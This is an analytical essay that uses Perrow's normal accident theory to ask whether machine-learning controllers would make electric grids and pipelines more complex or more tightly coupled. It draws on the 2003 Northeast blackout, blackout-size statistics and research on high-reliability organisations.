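# Machine-learning control of electric grids and pipelines on Perrow's chart of complexity and coupling

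## Perrow's two axes and how grids and pipelines are run

Normal accident theory explains why some technologies have accidents that careful design and competent staff cannot prevent. Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale University, began work on it in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and published it as a book in 1984. The updated edition, Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1999), contains a chart that rates 23 technologies and organisations by how complex the interactions among their parts are and how tightly those parts are coupled. The chart includes power grids but not pipelines.

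Engineers have since proposed, and in some places tried, grid and pipeline controllers whose rules come from machine learning instead of an engineer's formula. Such a controller could move a network on Perrow's chart towards more complexity or tighter coupling, or leave it where it was. The answer depends on exactly how Perrow defined complexity and coupling, and on how people run these networks without machine learning.

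### Complexity and coupling

Perrow assumes that design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and materials, and the environment can all fail. Engineers guard against single failures with backups, but Perrow studies cases where two or more failures, often small ones, interact in a way that nobody planned. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or quickly understand.

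One of his examples is the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis, which grazed a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. The wreck gashed the hull where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room and then along a shaft into the hot engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The cargo and the engines interacted because they were close together, though no designer had connected them. Perrow contrasts this with linear interactions, which belong to the planned sequence of work. He adds interactions that fall outside the sequence but are easy to see. For example, a crane operator whose load is about to drop on a boiler knows what will happen next.

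Complexity in this sense is a matter of degree and has little to do with sophistication. Perrow classifies the manufacture of F-16 fighter planes as linear, though it is not simple, and universities as complex. So whether a neural network with millions of parameters makes a grid interactively complex depends on the connections it creates, not on its size.

Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* lists eight characteristics of a complex system. Three concern layout and supply: parts are close together, subsystems connect with one another, and staff have few substitutes for what fails. The other five are directly relevant to control equipment.

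- A *common-mode connection* is a component that several others depend on, so that its failure disables them all. Perrow cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who argued that designers often add parts to reduce such failures and create new ones by doing so.
- In a *feedback loop*, the result of a process returns to influence the process. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier stage has one.
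- *Interacting controls* act on the same process, or on processes that affect each other. In a linear system each control has a single purpose and stands apart from the rest.
- *Indirect information* means that operators read a sign of the equipment's state instead of the state itself. The operators at Three Mile Island could tell what the automatic system had ordered a valve to do, but had no way of knowing what the valve had done.
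- *Limited understanding* is a gap in knowledge of the process. At one chemical plant that Perrow describes, operators lowered the fuel gas pressure and judged the effect by a temperature reading. The engineers learned only after an accident that the two did not move together over the whole range.

Tight coupling means that a system has so little slack that a disturbance in one part reaches others before anyone can delay it or substitute for what failed. Processing cannot wait, the steps come in a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or people. The buffers and substitutes are the ones designers planned, whereas staff in a loosely coupled system can often improvise. Improvisation is sometimes possible in tightly coupled systems too. At Three Mile Island, the crew kept coolant moving with two pumps that nobody had designed for cooling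 the core.

Perrow derives two kinds of accident from the two scales. In a system accident, several failures interact in a way nobody anticipated. Three Mile Island had four failures, three of which had happened before, and by his account the operators would have easily handled any of the four on its own. In a component failure accident, the failures follow one another in an expected, comprehensible order, as when a dam breaks. Component failure accidents are far more common and can kill more people.

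In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) reserves the term "system accident" for cases where everyone tries very hard to play safe but failures still interact. He excludes Chernobyl, Bhopal and Fukushima because he blames management for them and holds that complexity and coupling only made them worse. A blackout is therefore not a system accident just because it is large.

Perrow wrote about failures, so his account needs a small extension to cover software. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that parts can interact unsafely even when they all work as designed. A trained controller, for example, may do exactly what its training rewarded and still cause harm. Dulac and colleagues also argue that tight coupling creates interactive complexity. If so, the two axes are not fully independent.

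### The chart and the remedies

Perrow's chart has complexity increasing from left to right and coupling increasing from bottom to top.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Power grids, dams, rail transport, marine transport, airways, some continuous processing (drugs, bread) | Nuclear plants, nuclear weapons accidents, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions, military early warning, DNA |
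| **Loose coupling** | Assembly-line production, most manufacturing, trade schools, junior colleges, single-goal agencies such as the post office | Universities, mining, research and development firms, military adventures, multi-goal agencies such as welfare |

Perrow's chart places the grid in the upper left, with the dams, as linear and tightly coupled. Brown (2018) explains in *Keeping the Lights On* that the coupling is tight because producers must generate electricity at the moment customers use it, since storage has rarely been worth its cost. The linear rating implies that when a grid fails, its operators should be able to follow what is happening. Perrow returned to the grid in later work. Dulac and colleagues dispute his original placement and hold that the utility grid management that other researchers had studied was neither complex nor tightly coupled by Perrow's definitions.

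A system's quadrant affects who should be in charge of it. According to Perrow, a tightly coupled system needs central authority because events move fast and only the top of the organisation has a view of the whole. A complex system needs authority close to the equipment, since only the people there can make sense of an odd combination of small failures. A system that is both tightly coupled and complex needs both arrangements at once, and Perrow saw no clear way to have them short of massive redesign. A tightly coupled but linear system needs only central authority, so a central control room suits it well. If learned controllers made a grid more complex, moving it to the right on the chart, central control would suit it less well.

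Perrow proposes three remedies for systems that are complex, tightly coupled and able to kill hundreds of people at once: abandoning them, scaling them back sharply, or completely redesigning them to make their interactions more linear and their coupling looser. He wanted to abandon nuclear power. In his 2012 essay, he favours redesigning systems into modules so that a failure in one does not spread to the next, and would abandon only systems that cannot be divided this way.

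Dulac and colleagues call this too pessimistic. They say Perrow considers only one engineering measure, redundancy, and he is right that it adds complexity. But engineers can also remove hazards, fit interlocks or decouple parts, and many of these measures make a system simpler. Perrow's third remedy is redesign of this kind, so the disagreement is narrower than it sounds. Redesign is the relevant remedy for grids and pipelines, because no country is going to give up electricity. Perrow also gives examples of technologies that moved in the safer direction. The jet engine is less complex than the piston engine, and separation rules loosened the coupling of air traffic control. A new controller could likewise make a grid less complex or less tightly coupled.

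### How operators keep a grid in balance

North America has three large alternating-current networks. *What's wrong with the electric grid?* (Lerner, 2014) explains that all generators within each network turn in step at 60 cycles per second, or 60 hertz. If customers draw more power than the generators supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls throughout the network. Very small deviations matter. By Lerner's figures, a drop of 0.03 hertz in the eastern network corresponds to a loss of one gigawatt of delivered power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

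Operators correct an imbalance in layers, each slower than the one before. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control*, a reference document from the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, names four: inertial, primary, secondary and tertiary control.

*Inertia* acts first and involves no decision. The heavy rotors of turbines and generators store energy in their motion. When a power station drops out, the remaining rotors immediately release some of that energy and slow down. The more spinning mass, the more slowly the frequency falls, a relation engineers write as the swing equation. Solar plants and batteries connect through inverters, which are power electronics with no rotor, so they add no inertia of this kind.

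*Primary control* acts within seconds. NERC's *Frequency Response Standard Background Document* (2012) describes it as an immediate response from local devices, chiefly the governors on generators, but also motors that draw less power as they slow. A governor measures the speed of its own machine and admits more steam or water when the speed drops. It follows a simple rule. With a common setting, a fall of 0.1 per cent in frequency raises output by 2 per cent of the machine's rating, so a 500-megawatt unit adds 10 megawatts. This stops the fall but leaves the frequency below 60 hertz.

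*Secondary control* returns the frequency to its scheduled value. A computer at the balancing authority, which matches supply and demand in one area, calculates the area's imbalance and sends new targets to selected generators. Engineers call this automatic generation control. NERC's definition of secondary control, reproduced in ps-wiki's *Secondary Control* (2025), gives a time frame of minutes and includes manual adjustments by the dispatcher.

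*Tertiary control* frees the reserves that secondary control has used up. NERC's January 2012 draft of the background document gives the example of economic dispatch, in which a program looks for the cheapest combination of generator outputs that meets demand without overloading a line. Many operators run it every five minutes. Operators control voltage separately because it varies from place to place, while frequency is common to the whole network. They hold voltage steady with generators, capacitor banks and adjustable transformers.

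These layers would help little if the loss of one line overloaded the next. Power spreads over every path between source and user rather than following a chosen route, so a change at any point alters the load at every other point, "often in ways not anticipated or easily controlled", as Lerner puts it. This is close to Perrow's description of a complex interaction, although he rated the grid as linear.

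The industry's main protection is the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any single line, generator or transformer. It took shape after the blackout of November 1965, which began when an incorrectly set circuit breaker tripped. To meet the rule, operators run lines below their limits. If two parallel lines can carry 1,000 megawatts each, together they may carry only 1,000, since either might have to take the whole load. Control-room software simulates the loss of each major element every few minutes and lists the losses the grid would not survive. After a real loss, operators have to rearrange flows until the grid could survive another. In North America they commonly have about half an hour to do this, and the rule does not cover a second, unrelated loss during that time.

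Protective relays are the fastest equipment. A relay measures current and voltage at one place and opens a circuit breaker within a fraction of a second if the readings cross a preset limit. This protects the line or generator from damage but also takes it out of service, and the power moves onto neighbouring equipment, whose relays may then trip as well. In a cascade, each outage overloads or disturbs other equipment and causes the next.

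Perrow's complaint about tight coupling, that nobody has time to step in, applies to some layers but not others. Inertia, governors and relays have always acted too fast for people to intervene, but a dispatcher has minutes. Replacing a governor with a learned controller therefore doesn't reduce the time people have to respond, while letting one take over dispatch might.

### How operators run a pipeline

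A pipeline has fewer layers than a grid. In an oil or fuel line, pumps along the route push the liquid forward, and valves throttle the flow or isolate a section. Gas lines use compressors instead of pumps. Controllers in a central room may supervise thousands of kilometres of pipe through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which brings measurements to the control room and carries commands back. Local devices guard against the worst errors. A pump shuts down by itself when pressure climbs too high, and relief valves divert liquid into a tank.

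A pipeline is tightly coupled in pressure and loosely coupled in supply, because pressure changes travel much faster than the liquid does. If a valve closes suddenly on moving liquid, the liquid behind it piles up and a pressure wave runs back along the pipe at roughly a kilometre per second. The wave covers 100 kilometres in less than two minutes, while the liquid, which moves at about walking pace, takes most of a day. Excess pressure can therefore burst a pipe before a controller has finished reading the alarm. An interruption in supply may take days to reach customers, who can meanwhile draw on storage tanks at the far end.

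Because gas compresses, a gas pipeline also holds a reserve in the pipe itself, called linepack. When customers take out more gas than suppliers put in, the pressure falls gradually and the line can keep delivering, often for hours. Electric grids have had little comparable storage, apart from a few seconds of inertia and, more recently, batteries.

On the complexity axis, a pipeline looks mostly linear, since product enters at one end and leaves at the other. The clearest sign of complexity is that operators have to monitor it indirectly. The pipe is usually underground, so they rely on pressure, flow and temperature readings from scattered points. A drop in pressure may mean a leak, but it may also mean that someone has started a pump downstream or that a pocket of vapour has formed in the line.

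### Learned controllers

A learned controller is software whose rule for turning measurements into actions was fitted to data or simulated experience instead of written by an engineer. Anyone can read the rule of the governor described above and predict its response. A learned controller's rule is usually a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. An engineer can inspect each number without learning much about how the network will behave.

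Some learned controllers imitate. Their developers collect many examples of a situation together with a good action, taken from operators' records or from a slow optimisation program, and adjust the network until it reproduces the actions. Others come from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Nobody would permit trial and error on a working grid, so it takes place in a simulator, in a cycle:

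1. The simulator supplies a state, such as the load on every line and the output of every generator.
2. The network turns the state into an action, for example a new output for one generator.
3. The simulator calculates the next state.
4. A formula written by the developers turns the result into a single number, the reward. It might subtract points for fuel cost, for voltage outside its limits and, heavily, for a blackout.
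5. The training program adjusts the network so that actions which led to higher rewards become more likely.

The cycle may repeat millions of times. Training adjusts the controller to raise the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁, r₂, … are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. Because the sum includes later rewards, the controller can accept a slightly lower reward now to avoid an overload later. This ability, which a simple threshold rule lacks, is a large part of the method's appeal.

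The same training procedure also causes weaknesses, because it shapes behaviour only in situations that the simulator produces, and a simulator contains only the equipment and faults its designers thought to include. It is least likely to contain the unplanned combinations of failures that Perrow wrote about. The reward formula can also leave out something that operators care about. Developers can test a controller on cases kept out of the training, but those cases generally come from the same simulator.

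How far a mistake by the software spreads depends on how the software is connected to the equipment. In advisory mode, the software recommends an action and a person decides whether to take it, while in closed-loop control the action goes straight to the equipment. In intermediate arrangements, a conventional program may check each action against fixed limits and block those that break them, or the controller may act alone within a narrow band and hand over to a person outside it. Advisory mode is possible only where a person has time to decide, which means dispatch on a grid and much of the routine work on a pipeline. It offers less protection if operators have only a minute to judge each recommendation and have got used to accepting them all.

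### Seven questions for each case

The seven questions here were written for this comparison and are based on Perrow's two lists. The first five come from his marks of complexity and the last two from his marks of tight coupling. Perrow himself did not devise a test for controllers.

1. Does the controller add a common-mode link, such as one trained program at many sites or one data feed that many devices rely on?
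2. Does it add a feedback loop that was not there before?
3. Does it add interacting controls, by acting on something that a relay, a person or another controller also adjusts?
4. Does it add indirect information, so that staff see an estimate or a score where they used to see a measurement?
5. Does it add behaviour nobody understands, in the sense that no engineer could say beforehand what it will do in an unusual state?
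6. Does it remove time to intervene?
7. Does it remove a fallback, for instance spare line capacity, an older control system, or staff who can still do the job by hand?

Each question compares the controller with whatever did the job before. Every automatic controller, including a governor, forms a feedback loop, so the answer to the second question is yes only if the controller creates a new loop, for example when one controller's actions change the data another responds to. The answers are matters of degree, like the ratings on the chart. They don't indicate how often accidents will happen, and a controller with several yes answers may still prevent more trouble than it causes.

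For accidents that involved no learned controller, the questions are about the equipment or program most central to the accident, such as an alarm system, a relay setting or a billing computer. These accidents give some idea of how much harm each mark has caused when it came from ordinary software or hardware.

A grid is already near the top of the chart, where coupling is tightest, and its fastest layers already leave people no time to intervene. A pipeline's tanks and linepack give its operators hours to respond, but a controller could shorten that time by running the line with less in reserve. The last two questions could therefore matter more for pipelines than for grids.

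## Where Perrow placed the power grid

Perrow's chart rates the power grid as tightly coupled and linear. In a chapter on the grid in *The Next Catastrophe*, Perrow (2007) instead describes the grid that failed in 2003 as tightly coupled and "interactively complex", and near the end of the chapter he again groups the grid with complex, tightly coupled systems. This rating would move it from the upper left of the chart to the upper right, beside nuclear and chemical plants. Perrow doesn't mention the chart in the chapter or explain why he changed the rating.

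### A complex grid with a good record

Much of Perrow's evidence fits his old rating equally well. He finds that accidents with several interacting failures are "quite rare" on the grid, and that single failures, such as an overload in hot weather, are much more likely to cause trouble. In the 1990s American demand for electricity rose by 35 per cent, but capacity rose by only 18 per cent. He remarks that large failures under those conditions can be explained without a fancy theory, and that a theory is needed to explain why there were so few.

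Perrow explains this by the way the grid grew. Local utilities, each a monopoly in its own area, connected their lines so that a utility short of power could buy it from a neighbour at a reasonable price. Nobody planned the whole network. A voluntary reliability council was at the top, followed by ten regional councils, about 150 control centres and more than 3,000 local utilities. The control centres acted more like traffic police than commanders. The utilities also kept spare generating capacity, paid for shared research, charged roughly cost price for the use of lines and followed common technical standards.

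Perrow's chart came with the advice that tightly coupled, linear systems need central authority, yet the grid he admires had very little. Perhaps the grid was actually complex, so people near the equipment needed the authority to act. Or perhaps a tightly coupled system can manage without central authority if its members share standards and keep reserves. Perrow doesn't choose between these explanations. The second fits the equipment better, since governors and relays act locally but follow rules that engineers set in advance.

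A near miss in Ontario in May 2005 also leaves the rating open. By Perrow's account, an operator made a switching mistake after routine maintenance and caused a short circuit on a 500,000-volt line. The circuit breaker meant to guard against such errors took three times as long as it should have to operate. The system went through four major swings before it settled, and engineers at the utility estimated that it came within about 18 seconds of a massive blackout in two countries. Perrow stresses that the two failures were independent. Still, the sequence is easy to follow. The operator made a mistake, the breaker was slow, and everything connected to the line came under strain. By Perrow's own definitions, that looks more like a component failure accident than a system accident.

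A learned controller would replace simple devices that, in Perrow's history, kept large failures rare for decades with the help of ample reserves. That record would be much harder to beat than the record of an overloaded grid with too few lines.

### Amin's learning agents

Massoud Amin, an electrical engineer, proposed something close to a learned controller in a 2000 article that Perrow quotes at length. Amin wanted to put a sensor, a microprocessor and an actuator on every generator, transformer and bus (a junction where lines and equipment meet). Each component would become an "intelligent agent" that manages its own performance and coordinates with the others to benefit the whole grid. The agent at a bus would try to keep its voltage and power flow within limits while other agents and the goals of the power system's managers changed the conditions around it. The agents would gradually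 adapt and improve as conditions changed.

Amin's reason was that no single centre could monitor and manage all of the grid's interactions in real time. The existing arrangements were slow. In 2000, control centres still did much of their coordination by telephone, and much of the transmission equipment dated from the 1950s. *Preventing Blackouts*, an article in Scientific American, says that the 2003 cascade moved too fast for operators to follow on decades-old monitoring equipment, let alone control. Since operators cannot make decisions at that speed, an automatic agent does not take any away from them.

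Perrow understood that these devices would learn, and he compares them to voice-recognition programs, which improve as they encounter slightly different contexts. He also infers that when utilities add a new area to the grid, its agents would organise themselves and prompt the neighbouring section to reconfigure, a point he had not found anyone discussing. He notes that a chemical plant or a hospital cannot grow in this way.

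Perrow favours the kind of electronic devices that Amin proposed. At the end of the chapter, he writes that for a grid to carry power over long distances and stay reliable, the industry should invest more in such devices and government should regulate much more strictly to stop wholesalers from manipulating the market. He is sceptical of the hope, which he attributes to most engineers, that enough agents would make the grid as free of risk as the Internet. But his stated worry about the agents themselves concerns the people who program them. After describing Enron's trading in California, he writes that the agents "can be programmed to commit fraud".

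Oddly, Perrow did not apply his own list of warning signs to this proposal. One reason may be that he uses the word "agent" loosely. He writes of thousands of intelligent agents as if the grid already had them, and his example of a sophisticated automatic device is the relay. The good record he describes therefore belongs to devices with fixed rules and is not evidence about devices that change their own rules as they operate.

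Applying the seven questions to Amin's agents is less reassuring. The agents would add feedback loops and interacting controls, because each agent's actions change the voltages and flows that the others respond to. If they all keep learning, each also changes what the others learn. They would probably add behaviour nobody understands, since an agent that adapts in service differs from the one engineers tested. Where software replaced a telephone call between control centres, people would have less time to intervene. The remaining answers depend on choices that Amin's description leaves open, such as whether one manufacturer supplies the same program everywhere, what the control room can see, and whether staff can still run the grid by hand.

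However, an agent tied to one component can also keep trouble from spreading. If it keeps its own voltage within limits, its neighbours have less to correct, and a local device doesn't depend on a distant computer or a long communication link. So the proposal could loosen the coupling between regions while making each region harder to understand. *For the Good of the Grid* (Amin, 2008) still listed congestion, computer security and efficiency among the challenges facing power networks, eight years after the article that Perrow quotes.

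### Deregulation, trading and ownership

Perrow thought the main danger came from how Congress had reorganised the industry. The Energy Policy Act of 1992 began to open electricity to competition, and later rules separated power generation from transmission. Utilities had built the links between their areas as insurance and used them only intermittently. After deregulation, traders used them heavily to move power from where it was cheap to where it was expensive. In 2000, when this trade surged, the number of times operators had to shift power off loaded lines rose sixfold in two months.

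Another problem was reactive power, the part of the current that is out of step with the voltage. A grid needs it to keep its voltage up, and needs more when power travels further. But a generator that produces reactive power has less ordinary power to sell, and under the new rules the transmission companies could not make generators supply enough. Perrow adopts Lerner's conclusion that the rules coupled the grid more tightly while making its control more diffuse.

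Ownership became more concentrated as well. Among investor-owned utilities, the ten largest held 36 per cent of generating capacity in 1992 and 54 per cent by the end of 2000. Perrow objects partly because large companies can manipulate prices, and partly because they build large stations whose loss does more damage.

Perrow's figures on reliability are weaker than his account of the mechanism. The United States had 41 major outages in the first half of the 1990s and 58 in the second half, and the average number of customers affected rose from 355,000 to 410,000. Even if outages occurred at random at a constant rate, two five-year counts would differ by at least this much about one time in ten. Demand was also outgrowing capacity throughout the decade, which would have strained a regulated grid too. Perrow concedes that it would take two or three decades to measure deregulation's effect on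 reliability.

Even so, to judge a learned controller fairly, engineers have to consider what the market does with any capacity it frees. Suppose a controller manages flows so well that a line can safely carry 10 per cent more. The coupling loosens if operators keep that 10 per cent in reserve, but if traders use it, the slack is gone and the grid depends on the controller.

### What the sizes of blackouts reveal

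Dobson, Carreras and Newman, who model blackouts mathematically, think that something like this happens on every grid. According to Claims Journal (2014), Newman and Carreras were discussing a blackout when they realised that a sandpile model might help explain it. In that model, grains fall on a pile one at a time until the slope is so steep that a single grain can start a slide. Most slides are small, but occasionally one carries away much of the pile.

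Their main evidence is statistical. If the parts of a grid failed independently, very large blackouts would be almost impossible, because many unrelated failures would have to coincide. The chance that a blackout exceeds size s would then fall exponentially, roughly as e^(−s/a), where a is a constant. In 22 years of outage data from the eastern and western networks, Dobson and his colleagues instead found a power law, in which the chance falls as s^(−k) for some constant k. A power law makes very large blackouts much more likely. If one blackout in 10 exceeds a certain size, the exponential rule predicts that one in 10,000 exceeds four times that size, while a power law with k equal to 1, chosen here for illustration, predicts one in 40.

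They explain it by the way utilities respond to stress. Growing demand pushes lines towards their limits, utilities upgrade the lines, and the upgrades let customers draw more power, which brings the stress back. In a simulation of this cycle, the researchers compared several rules for deciding which lines to upgrade:

- upgrading lines as they approach their loading limits;
- upgrading lines that took part in a cascade, after the event, which led to fuller use of the grid;
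- upgrading lines wherever the grid no longer meets the N-1 rule, which reduced the number of small outages.

None of these rules was better than the others at reducing the chance of large blackouts. Making individual lines more reliable even increased the chance of the larger blackouts, because in the model this amounts to running with less margin.

Perrow and the modellers agree that grids run too close to their limits, and Newman also blames economic pressure. But the simulated cycle requires only rising demand and upgrades that respond to stress, and a regulated monopoly has both. On this view, deregulation may have worsened an existing problem. The 1965 blackout, which happened under regulation, is consistent with this.

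The power law that the modellers cite in support of Perrow's account supports only half of it. It is good evidence that failures depend on one another, as they would under tight coupling, but much weaker evidence about whether operators can understand what is happening. A sandpile follows one simple, well-known rule and still produces slides of every size. Physicists call such a system complex because of its statistics, while Perrow's complexity concerns what the people in charge can see and understand. A grid could therefore have power-law blackouts and still sit in the upper left of his chart.

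The simulation suggests that fewer small outages under a learned controller would be poor evidence of safety. The controller might leave large outages as likely as before, or make them more likely by using up the grid's safety margin. Engineers would have to compare blackouts of all sizes with and without the controller, after demand had grown to use the capacity it freed.

### Grid size and the problem of short records

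Perrow's wish to break up concentrations raises the question of whether smaller grids would be safer. *Is the Power Grid Too Big?* (Buildings, 2014) describes a study of this question based on the western United States grid, which has more than 16,000 nodes. Work by Dobson, Carreras and Newman indicates that growth helps up to a point, after which the added risk of very large blackouts offsets the benefit of fewer small ones. The National Academies' *Enhancing the Resilience of the Nation's Electricity System* (2017) gives the more usual engineering view, that joining grids together made them more reliable by giving power more paths to follow. Both can be true because the connections that let a grid get help from its neighbours can also let disturbances spread between them.

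In 2012, Mazur and Metcalfe compared the records of three American grids, found no relation between size and reliability, and concluded that normal accident theory does not predict how well a grid performs. Brown objects that their data cover only 2007 to 2010 and so exclude the 2003 blackout. She argues that normal accidents happen decades apart, so about three years of records cannot be evidence for or against the theory.

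A rough calculation supports her point. Suppose that very large blackouts arrive at random, on average once in 38 years, the gap between the northeastern blackouts of 1965 and 2003. A three-year record would then have a 92 per cent chance of containing none, and still an 85 per cent chance if the rate doubled. Another problem with the comparison is that size is not one of Perrow's axes. A large grid can be simpler than a small one if its parts affect each other in fewer hidden ways.

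The same arithmetic applies to a pilot trial of a learned controller. Three years without a major blackout would provide almost no evidence about the risk of one, although the trial could provide a good deal of evidence about voltage, fuel cost and everyday faults.

### Research on operators who seldom fail

Another school of researchers studies why some organisations, which it calls high-reliability organisations, do dangerous work with so few serious failures. *Organizing for Reliability* recounts that this research began with US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. Early case studies also covered grid operations. Brown compares this research with normal accident theory and asks what power engineers could learn from each, since with few exceptions they have ignored both.

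High-reliability researchers study organisations that do well to find out why. They emphasise frequent training, which gives operators practice with unfamiliar behaviour, and authority for junior staff to act. They also value duplication, so that a second person or device can catch what the first one missed. Perrow distrusts it because it adds complexity. This disagreement affects how a grid should be staffed. One group of engineers found that blackouts are more frequent during peak demand and recommended doubling the number of operators then. Brown replies that most utilities already add staff at those times, and the risk persists.

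She offers an explanation from each side. Perrow's theory suggests that a grid becomes more tightly coupled as load rises. At low demand, operators can replace a hydroelectric plant with a coal plant, but at the peak they have few spare plants left. High-reliability researchers would ask whether the extra staff cooperate and pay attention. If coupling does rise with load, a learned controller that works well on a mild April night has not yet been tested where it matters most, at peak load.

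Brown's discussion of digital relays makes the record of existing equipment look less impressive than Perrow's history does. Most substations have fully duplicated protection, yet relays still operate when they shouldn't, most commonly because of wrong settings, faulty logic or design errors. Duplication doesn't help when both relays have the same wrong setting. Comparisons with a learned controller should count these faults, because engineers can also make mistakes when they write rules by hand.

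Emery Roe and Paul Schulman did high-reliability research on the people who operate California's grid. Their book *Reliability and Risk* opens with a remark by the policy scholar Giandomenico Majone: "Knowing how something works is not the same as knowing how it can fail." Training in a simulator may teach a software controller how a grid works, but an experienced dispatcher has also seen it fail. If the controller takes over routine work, dispatchers get less of that experience, so the right comparison is between a crew that has relied on the software for years and a practised crew without it.

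High-reliability researchers choose successful organisations to study, so they cannot tell which habits caused the success, because unsuccessful organisations may share them. Dulac and colleagues add that the definition of a high-reliability organisation is too generous. It counts how often an organisation could have failed disastrously and did not, and almost any organisation still in business would qualify by that measure. They also point out that the researchers themselves stress these organisations' nearly complete technical knowledge, which rules out interactive complexity from the start.

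### Leveson's objection to both schools

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and one of Dulac's co-authors, rejects both schools. Dulac and colleagues argue that Perrow is too pessimistic and that high-reliability research underestimates uncertainty. The weakest part of their case is the claim that grid management is neither complex nor tightly coupled. They argue in detail that air traffic control and aircraft carriers are neither, because controllers can keep aircraft far apart and divide the sky into separate sectors, and carriers can delay or divert a landing in peacetime. They offer no such argument for the grid, where operators cannot confine the flow of power in the same way.

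Their own proposal, Leveson's accident model, is more useful. It treats safety as a matter of control, with accidents happening when nobody and nothing enforces a limit the system must stay within. One example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft lost in 1999. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a false signal that the software interpreted as a landing, so it shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software had each worked as designed, but the designers had overlooked the interaction between them.

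In this model every controller, human or automatic, needs an accurate picture of what it controls, including its current state. A person who supervises an automatic controller also needs an accurate picture of the automation. Dulac and colleagues warn that accidents often follow when one part of a system changes and the others do not change with it. A learned controller's picture of the grid dates from its training, so it becomes outdated if a utility later builds a line or closes a power station, and both the controller and its supervisor may fail to detect the mismatch.

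With Leveson's approach, engineers can set a baseline without waiting decades for blackouts. They list the states the grid must never enter and ask whether the controller, the surrounding equipment and the staff together prevent those states. They don't have to predict every cause. As Dulac and colleagues observe, a ship carries lifeboats whatever might sink it. The N-1 rule similarly applies no matter why a line failed. A conventional program can check a learned controller's actions against that rule even if no engineer understands how the controller chose them. The rule doesn't give the same protection when two unrelated parts fail close together, which is the kind of accident Perrow's theory is about.

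## The 2003 Northeast blackout

The blackout of 14 August 2003 began in northern Ohio and spread across eight American states and Ontario. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the blackout cut off 61,800 megawatts of load in an area with about 50 million people. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days. Perrow adds that 22 nuclear plants shut down, Cleveland lost its water supply and New York City alone needed 800 elevator rescues.

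The blackout did not involve a machine-learning controller. For most of the afternoon, the operators had time to act but did not know that they needed to. Then protective relays began disconnecting lines faster than anyone could respond.

### The slow phase

The utility FirstEnergy ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron. Its reliability coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), monitored a wider region. American Electric Power (AEP) was a neighbouring utility, and PJM was AEP's coordinator. The main lines discussed below all operate at 345,000 volts.

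| Time (Eastern) | On the grid | In the control rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | | MISO's state estimator stops giving usable results |
| 13:00 | | A MISO analyst gets it working but then forgets to restart its automatic runs |
| 13:31 | The Eastlake 5 generator (597 megawatts) shuts down | FirstEnergy does not check whether it could survive another loss |
| 14:02 | The Stuart-Atlanta line in southern Ohio touches a tree and trips | MISO's state estimator does not receive the change |
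| 14:14 | | FirstEnergy's alarm software stalls |
| 14:54 | | FirstEnergy's backup server fails |
| 15:05:41 | Harding-Chamberlin touches a tree at 44 per cent of its rating | Neither FirstEnergy nor MISO notices |
| 15:32:03 | Hanna-Juniper touches a tree at 88 per cent | MISO detects an overload and phones FirstEnergy |
| 15:41:35 | Star-South Canton touches a tree at 93 per cent of its emergency rating | A FirstEnergy operator tells the computer staff that something is badly wrong |
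| 16:05:57 | Sammis-Star trips and the cascade begins | |
| 16:10:45 | The Northeast separates from the rest of the eastern network | |

A state estimator is a program that computes the condition of the grid by finding voltages and flows that fit both the available measurements and a model of which lines are in service. If the model includes a line that is out, the program may fail to find a solution. This happened to MISO twice. The first time, an analyst corrected the model, but he had switched off the trigger that ran the program every five minutes and went to lunch without switching it back on. Staff discovered this at about 14:40, and the program then failed again because its model still included the Stuart-Atlanta line, which was out. A MISO operator believed the line was in service until a call to PJM at about 15:29 established that it was not.

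The Task Force found by simulation that the loss of the Stuart-Atlanta line had no significant effect on flows or voltages in FirstEnergy's area. The loss contributed to the blackout only because it kept a program in another company's control room from working. Perrow described the same kind of interaction on the tanker, between things that no designer had meant to connect.

FirstEnergy's failure did more harm because nothing alerted the operators to it. The alarm program stalled while handling one event, and new data piled up until they overflowed. At 14:41 the server running the program failed and a backup took over, as designed. But the program was still stalled when it moved to the backup, which failed 13 minutes later. Screens that normally refreshed within three seconds took up to 59 seconds. The pens on several paper charts drew a flat line at the last valid reading. Automatic pages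 alerted the computer staff, who restarted the main server at 15:08, saw all its processes running and believed they had fixed the problem. They did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working again.

Throughout this time FirstEnergy's system generally kept collecting valid measurements and sending them to MISO and AEP. Its operators could have looked through the displays one by one, but they took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing had changed.

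FirstEnergy's operators also discounted what people told them by telephone. At 14:32 AEP reported that Star-South Canton had tripped and reconnected. FirstEnergy had no alarm for it and did not follow up. AEP called again at 15:19, got the same answer, and then treated its own reading as a fluke. The Perry nuclear plant called three times, twice about electrical spikes and then to warn that it was close to shutting down. A tree-trimming crew that had watched the contact on Hanna-Juniper named the wrong line, and the operator's screen showed power flowing normally on that line. The operators worked in separate rooms and kept separate handwritten logs, so they seldom put these clues together.

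At 15:56 PJM warned that the Sammis-Star line was over its emergency limit, but FirstEnergy could not confirm this. FirstEnergy had rated the line at 1,310 megavolt-amperes, whereas PJM, MISO and AEP used an emergency rating of 1,076. The Task Force did not determine how the ratings came to differ.

The Task Force attributes the three tree contacts in FirstEnergy's area to trees that had grown too tall, rather than to lines sagging under excessive load, since each line was within its rating. Each loss shifted power onto the remaining lines. When Hanna-Juniper tripped, the load on Star-South Canton rose from 82 to 120 per cent of its normal rating. After Star-South Canton failed too, the smaller lines feeding Cleveland and Akron overheated and sagged, and 16 of them eventually tripped.

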